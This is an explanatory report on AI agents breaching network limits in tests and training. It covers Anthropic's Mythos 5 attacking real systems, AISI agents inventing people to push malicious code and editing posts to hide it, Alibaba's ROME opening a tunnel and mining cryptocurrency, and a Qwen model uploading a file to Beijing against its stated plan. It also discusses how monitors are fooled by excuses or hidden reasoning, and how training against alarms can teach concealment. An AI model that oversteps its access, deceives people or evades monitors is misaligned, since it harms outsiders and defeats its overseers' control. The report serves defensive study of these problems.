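After the incidents, Anthropic built another monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since the company designed it with those incidents in mind.

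### A training choice that favoured usability

Anthropic could have made Mythos 5 more cautious, but it chose a version that its employees preferred to use. It trained one version on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure on them. It trained another version without these tasks and penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions.

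Employees found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the extra tasks made a model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

The company now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a partly trained version of the model and trained it further on a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic also no longer thinks the tasks were a major cause of laziness.

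Persistence also makes agents under network restrictions both more useful and more dangerous. A persistent agent may respond to a missing library by finding another permitted source, but it may also respond to an impossible task by attacking someone else's computer. Developers can try to train it to recognize the difference, but Anthropic doesn't expect this or any other layer of protection to work every time.

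### The rules of August

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. After adding protections, it resumed them, first internally and then with partners. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic's repairs therefore delayed its research, as OpenAI's did.

The new rules apply to any cybersecurity evaluation of an unreleased model that runs without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic, the evaluation should by default have no connection except to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. Beforehand, the evaluator should let the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that the task has a solution. During the run, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

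Anthropic also now wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording still applies if someone has left a connection open. The earlier wording gave Claude a reason to think that any website it reached must be fake.

These rules allowed exceptions. If an outside evaluator needed internet access, Anthropic would work with the evaluator to decide whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that exceeded its permitted scope.

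### Milder cases and the October decision

The next disclosure concerned much less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
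- It got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. One form contained a police tip that Claude had made up, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the four attacks.

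The October cases matter because they happened during ordinary work. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the disclosure, describes tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. In September, Anthropic had considered the behaviour in the four attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. The October cases don't refute this, since they were far milder, but in most of them Claude also worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

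The fetch-tool cases also differ from most of the workarounds in Boundary-Bench. Getting a library from another permitted source follows the network rule, but making a fetch tool do something its limits were meant to prevent violates that rule, even if the agent is only trying to read a harmless page.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, not just those for cybersecurity, until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. This doesn't change the network settings of customers who use Claude Code. The August arrangement for outside evaluators who need internet access appears to be separate.

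Anthropic thinks that prompts that more clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the October cases. But users give Claude ambiguous tasks every day, and an evaluation with clear instructions would not show how Claude handles ambiguity. The company therefore also relies on alignment training and classifiers.

### A British test with deliberate internet access

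The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools, and that AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also turned off the companies' cybersecurity classifiers.

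AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

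AISI discovered the problem on 28 July through a security alert about unusual traffic, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. But AISI acknowledges that a monitor designed for the evaluation could have reacted sooner, and that in several cases harm was avoided only because individual people were vigilant.

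The British test weakens the argument that Claude attacked real systems only because Anthropic had told it there was no internet, because Mythos 5 behaved similarly when the access was intentional. But AISI's setup had other faults. AISI never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the agent think the task had no permitted solution. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. Still, in some runs the agents went beyond the task even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

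### Realism against isolation

The desire for realistic tests may also have contributed to the incidents at Irregular. A source cited in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said that the environments had internet access to give a realistic picture of the models' abilities, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures. This differs somewhat from Anthropic's description of a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. OpenAI reported a similar case with Irregular, in which its models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company.

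Evaluators can get some of what they want from the internet without an open connection. They can provide most tools through a mirror or an allowlist, and AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. For research tasks that only involve reading, they can use stored pages, though the scores may not be comparable with those from the live web. They can use an imitation website to test whether Claude submits a form it shouldn't.

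The impression that an action has real consequences is the hardest thing to simulate. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. The company can't tell how many of those actions the models would also have taken on the real internet. A model might also behave well because it suspects a test. Anthropic adds that many training tasks are simulations too, so a model may tend to assume it is in one when unsure.

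This is the best argument for keeping some live tests. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and an AI system playing the maintainer might have revealed to the agent that it was in a simulation. A company that never tests its models on the live internet may first learn how they behave there from its customers, whose agents can reach real websites.

The best argument against live tests is that outsiders bear much of the risk. Neither the maintainer in the British case nor the companies that Claude attacked had agreed to take part in an experiment. Anthropic's and AISI's evaluations also involved many long runs with nobody watching each one.

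AISI has decided to keep allowing live internet access, but evaluators must justify it each time and use tighter network controls and a monitor that can block actions during the run. This seems more sensible than a permanent ban, particularly if the agents can reach only real websites that the evaluator owns or whose owners have agreed to the test. These sites would have genuine certificates and registration records, so a model that checked them would find they were real. Blocking all other connections by default would keep the model away from everyone else's systems.

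## Blocked connections as a warning sign: Alibaba's training runs and Qwen agents

AISI learned what its agents were doing from a security alert about unusual traffic. While the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training ROME, a model for coding and other agent work, the company's firewall also flagged activity that nobody had requested. The team at first suspected an intruder or a faulty network setting.

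Alerts like these are most useful when ordinary work seldom triggers them. Coding agents run into network restrictions so often that a single refused connection is very weak evidence of misalignment, and the details of the request matter much more.

### How firewall alerts led to ROME

*Let It Flow*, the team's December 2025 report on ROME, describes the discovery. The model was practising tasks in sandboxes on Alibaba's servers, where it could call tools and run code. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from these servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or access machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

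The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs showed that the agent itself had started the commands that caused the traffic.

In the most striking case, the agent opened a remote-access tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address. Such a tunnel can let an outside machine in even when a firewall blocks incoming connections. The agent also diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt asked for tunnelling or mining, and the tasks did not require either.

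The match between the firewall's records and the model's logs is good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic, but it doesn't explain why the agent ran them. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, which suggests that it somehow served the agent's goal, but it is hard to see how mining would help an agent finish a coding task. The team also built training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and planted instructions or a hostile package in one of them could have caused similar traffic. In its account of the incident, the team doesn't discuss this possibility or say how many alerts or affected runs there were, so outsiders can't work out how often the behaviour occurred.

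At least one of the dangerous connections succeeded, since the agent used the tunnel after opening it. The firewall was therefore more useful for detecting these connections than for blocking them.

### What the team changed

The team searched the logs of its whole dataset for similar problems and sorted them into three groups: harmful actions, failures to respect limits people had set, and deceptive or hard-to-trace behaviour. It then created training tasks with hidden dangers. In one type, an agent with an ordinary code-editing job comes under subtle pressure to change protected system files because that would be the quickest way to finish. Other tasks contain prompt injections, malicious files or misleading tool descriptions.

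For each task, the team wrote or generated a record of an agent doing the work safely, for use in later training. This makes sense if the model had learned unsafe behavior, but it doesn't change the network restrictions. A default-deny rule on the training servers would have protected Alibaba whether the cause was the model's training, an attacker's text or a hostile package.

### Qwen3.8 and the invented addresses

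Qwen is Alibaba's main family of models. Many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Companies often do this to keep private data in-house. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, warned that running a model locally is not enough to keep data private if the model can use tools.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had given Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a defensive task from a Microsoft benchmark, which was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model did something else:

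1. It wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.
2. It listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read the network settings.
3. It tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing.
4. It checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, but calculated that this could mean up to 100 attempts a week on a service with 10 million weekly agent turns.

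Users had noticed something similar since August. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a guide to blocking such traffic, collects several of their reports. In one coding session, a smaller Qwen3.8 model named a documentation page but then tried 16 times to fetch invented Alibaba storage addresses instead. The developer of a plug-in that blocks these addresses recorded 367 attempts by a modified copy of Flash-Next. In a third report, which doesn't name the model, an agent opened 11 invented addresses with a tool for displaying web pages. All 11 requests went out, and one contained a fragment of the file the agent was working on, though none contained a secret.

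Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model had been downloaded more than three million times and that Alibaba had not responded to two news outlets by 27 October.

### Training habit or deliberate leak?

The innocent explanation is that the model is repeating something from its training. Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments and reward them for completing tasks. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains that if those environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model might have learned to do the same elsewhere. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said Cohere's models had also become creative in trying to escape their sandboxes, and that intent was hard to determine.

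The invented addresses support this explanation. They include dates and request numbers, as if copied from an agent's tool logs. Many also include the word "routify", the name of an internal Alibaba service that directs requests to models. However, InsiderLLM points out that the storage addresses use a different host from that service, and that no public information connects the two.

The worrying explanation is that someone deliberately trained the model to contact Alibaba. The model examined its surroundings before the upload and checked the result afterwards, as an attacker might. It also acted against its own stated plan. According to 林 (2026), in *加國 Cohere 揭露*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, found this the most disturbing part because a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have had no warning.

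The training explanation seems more likely. The test string had no value, and most of the users' reports involve attempts to download files, but downloading is a poor way to steal files. In the third report, Alibaba's server returned an access-denied message. Someone leaking data deliberately would probably choose a working destination less obviously linked to the model's maker. Cohere says it can't tell which explanation is right. It sells competing models and promotes them at the end of its post, but it has published the record and a script so that others can repeat its tests.

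In those tests, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and collected hundreds of completions. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on its watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Most of the second increase probably comes from the first, since a download command needs an address. Among completions with an address, the watchlist share would have risen only from about one in eight to one in four.

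Critics objected that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred naturally. That is a good reason not to treat 23% as the rate in normal use. The test still helps find the cause, because it suggests that the model associates saving a file with a particular Alibaba service, as the training explanation would predict.

A more decisive test would put valuable-looking private files in some sandboxes and only placeholder text in others, with a simulated storage service that accepts uploads. A model trained to steal data should upload the valuable-looking files more often, while file contents should have much less effect on the uploads of a model repeating an old habit.

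An accidental upload can expose private data just as a deliberate one can. A default-deny rule blocks both, so users can protect themselves without knowing whether an upload is deliberate.

### How much evidence is one blocked request?

Davidovich and colleagues gave agents ordinary tasks in Boundary-Bench, but 500 of the 2,051 fully recorded trials (24.4%) included a blocked network request. An operator can use this figure to help estimate how often a blocked request would be a sign of harm, but has to guess the other numbers the estimate needs.

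Suppose that one run in 10,000 is harmful, meaning that the agent is trying to do something seriously wrong, and that the restriction blocks a request in 90% of those runs. Let *p* be the share of all runs that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful runs that set off the alarm, and *o* the share of ordinary runs that do so:

chance that an alarm means harm = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *o*)

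With *p* = 0.0001, *h* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.244, the answer is about 1 in 2,700. Now suppose the operator counts only blocked requests to destinations with no apparent link to the task, and that these occur in 0.1% of ordinary runs and 50% of harmful ones. The answer becomes about 1 in 21. For a million runs, the numbers look like this:

| Runs counted | Ordinary | Harmful | Chance that a run is harmful |
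|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 999,900 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any blocked request | About 243,800 | 90 | About 1 in 2,700 |
| Blocked request to an unrelated destination | About 1,000 | 50 | About 1 in 21 |

At five minutes per run, a person would need about 20,000 hours to review every run with a blocked request, but fewer than 90 hours to review only those with an unrelated destination. But the narrower alarm misses half of the harmful runs, so it can't be the only safeguard.

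Only the 24.4% comes from an experiment. The rate of harmful runs, the 90%, the 0.1%, the 50% and the review time are invented for the example, and changing them can change the results a lot. If ordinary agents contacted unrelated destinations in 1% of runs instead of 0.1%, the 1 in 21 would become 1 in 200. If only the rate of harmful runs changed, to one in 1,000, the 1 in 21 would become 1 in 3.

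The 24.4% would be different elsewhere, because Davidovich and colleagues deliberately did not fit their allowlist to the tasks. A company that had studied its agents' needs would block fewer ordinary requests. If it blocked a tenth as many, the chance that a blocked request meant harm would rise to about 1 in 270. A well-chosen allowlist can therefore make both agents more useful and alarms more informative. However, Claude Code's auto mode sometimes refuses a connection only because Claude forgot to list a host, which adds harmless entries to the log.

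### Details that add information

A connection to a package registry is usually harmless, while one to an unfamiliar address on the company's own network is more suspicious. Cohere found that 23–36% of completions in one of its tests used the address from which cloud servers obtain temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials, although normal cloud software uses the same address. An agent fixing a date format on a laptop has little reason to contact it. Boundary-Bench blocked this address as well as applying its allowlist.

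Whether a request fits the task often matters more than where it goes. A request to a protein database is ordinary in a biology project but odd in a payroll program. A monitor can check whether the address, or a library that needs it, appears in the user's request or the project's files. It should be careful about addresses that appear only in a bug report or README, because an attacker could have planted them. Copilot's warnings include the command behind the blocked request, which also helps a reviewer judge whether the request fits the task.

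The operator can also compare runs of the same task. In Boundary-Bench, a few tasks produced most of the refusals, and among tasks that were impossible under the restrictions, 67.8% of trials had at least one refusal. If nearly every agent asks for the same data file, the task probably needs it. But a common request can still be harmful, because training can give every copy of a model the same bad habit. In OpenAI's July incident, most of the agents active on the message board joined the attack.

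Repeated connection attempts are a useful warning sign only after a clear refusal. Those in Boundary-Bench are weak evidence, because package installers retry automatically and the agents saw only an unexplained 403. Suppose the proxy instead returned a message that company policy forbids the connection, and, again using invented percentages, that 5% of the ordinary runs and 50% of the harmful runs in the table's last row kept trying. The operator would be left with 50 ordinary runs and 25 harmful ones, making one in three harmful, but would by then have missed three-quarters of the original harmful runs.

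Persistence also includes what an agent does after it is blocked. In another Cohere test, run offline, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to create temporary storage that required administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model found another way to get those rights. The incident didn't involve the network, but it is better evidence of a tendency to go around limits than a single failed upload is.

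The contents of a request can show whether it was a harmless test or an attempt to steal data, but a proxy log may not include them. If the proxy refuses to open an encrypted tunnel, the agent's program never sends the contents, and the proxy records only the host's name. An investigator then needs the agent's command history and the files it used. ROME's developers likewise had to combine the firewall's timestamps with the model's logs.

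An agent's report to the user also helps. An agent that mentions a blocked download and explains why it needed the file is easier to trust than one that hides it. Leaving it out is weaker evidence, because agents often omit failures from their reports. The agent in the upload experiment did so even when its task was harmless.

### Five causes of a blocked request

The same log entry can have very different causes. The table lists what an investigator might look for in each case and how to respond.

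| Cause | Supporting evidence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dependency | The task needs the file, and other agents request it too | Permit the source or supply a copy |
| Fabricated address | The address doesn't exist or appears nowhere in the task, and similar ones turn up in unrelated work | Keep blocking it and tell the model's developer |
| Prompt injection | The agent had just read text telling it to make the request | Stop the run and remove the text, then check what else the agent did |
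| Reckless pursuit of the task | The agent keeps looking for a way to finish despite signs that it may harm outsiders | Stop the run and check whether the task is possible |
| Deliberate evasion | The agent understands the rule, tries to defeat it and hides the attempt | Stop the run, keep the records and examine other runs of the same model |

The usual explanation in Boundary-Bench is a missing dependency, with agents looking for compilers, datasets and libraries. Agents probably often make up addresses too. InsiderLLM cites a study of 16 code models in which at least 5.2% of the package names suggested by commercial models, and 21.7% of those from open-source models, did not exist. A request for a nonexistent package normally goes to a real registry, which returns a "not found" message instead of a refusal. A request to a nonexistent host is more likely to appear in the log of blocked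 requests.

The causes can overlap. Qwen may have remembered or invented the address it tried to upload to, but nobody had asked for an upload, so calling the attempt a simple mistake would be too generous. ROME's mining clearly wasn't caused by a missing dependency, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell whether it came from an injected instruction or from behaviour the model learned in training.

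Whether an agent was reckless or deliberately evasive depends on what it understood. An agent that believes a real company is part of an exercise may be reckless, while one that knows the company is off limits and disguises its traffic is evading a rule. A blocked request alone doesn't show what the agent understood. Researchers can learn more by replaying the run with a clearer refusal or an easier task, as Anthropic did after its incidents. If the agent stops as soon as the rule is clear, deliberate evasion is a less likely explanation.

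### When nothing is blocked

The most dangerous runs may not appear in a log of refused connections. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations through an open connection, so the attacks were not blocked. An operator who sees no blocked requests should first check that the restriction is working.

Misuse can also go undetected on a permitted service. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a package service they were allowed to use. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) explains that a list of approved destinations would not have identified these messages. It proposes commitments about an agent's behaviour that someone can check against the agent's records. For a package service, the commitment could be that the agent only reads from it, and the records would then have to include each operation's type and result.

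The same paper discusses ROME. A commitment to contact only listed hosts could have exposed the tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records destinations, but it would have missed a tunnel or mining started inside a shell command. A firewall outside the agent's control covers more of these cases because it monitors the traffic itself, whichever program creates it.

### Monitors inside the laboratories

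A company that monitors its own agents can combine network logs with the agents' commands and reasoning. This makes it easier to find the cause of an alert, but someone still has to judge how serious it is. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after a monitoring tool flagged scanning during it, perhaps because scanning is fairly normal in a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their newer monitors catch the kind of behaviour seen in their own incidents. Outsiders would also need to know how often these monitors flag harmless runs to judge how useful they are in daily work. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught every harmful run but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, only about one alert in 100 would be correct.

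A company could handle this by monitoring runs in stages. A simple rule would select requests to unrelated destinations, a model would examine the records of those runs, and a person would review the few that still looked suspicious. But if every stage relied on the agent's written explanation, one convincing excuse could get a run past all of them. Qwen's reasoning contained no sign of the upload beforehand, and Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated.

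Monitoring only an agent's actions has limits too. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that when recent models were told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and AISI concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

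### The danger of training against the alarm

Penalising a model during training for every blocked request in a developer's log would punish a lot of honest work. An agent that doesn't know the allowlist can often find out whether a source is available only by trying it. A model trained to avoid blocked requests might also give up on tasks it could have finished with a different source that was permitted.

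The penalty could also teach the model to avoid setting off the alarm without giving up the harmful behaviour. It might learn to use a permitted service instead, or to misbehave only when the network is open. If the penalty also covered its written reasoning, the model might stop writing about such plans but still carry them out.

Penalizing actions is easier to justify than penalizing reasoning, because developers want models to stop attacking other systems. The risk is greatest when the penalty depends only on whether the firewall detected the attack.

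The ROME team's method may be safer because it gives the model examples of completing difficult tasks properly. But if the team judged the method only by a fall in firewall alerts, it could mistake better concealment for better behaviour. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping one source of evidence out of training, such as a record of all outgoing traffic, including traffic to permitted services. If blocked requests fall but unexplained transfers in that record do not, the model has probably learned to avoid triggering alerts.
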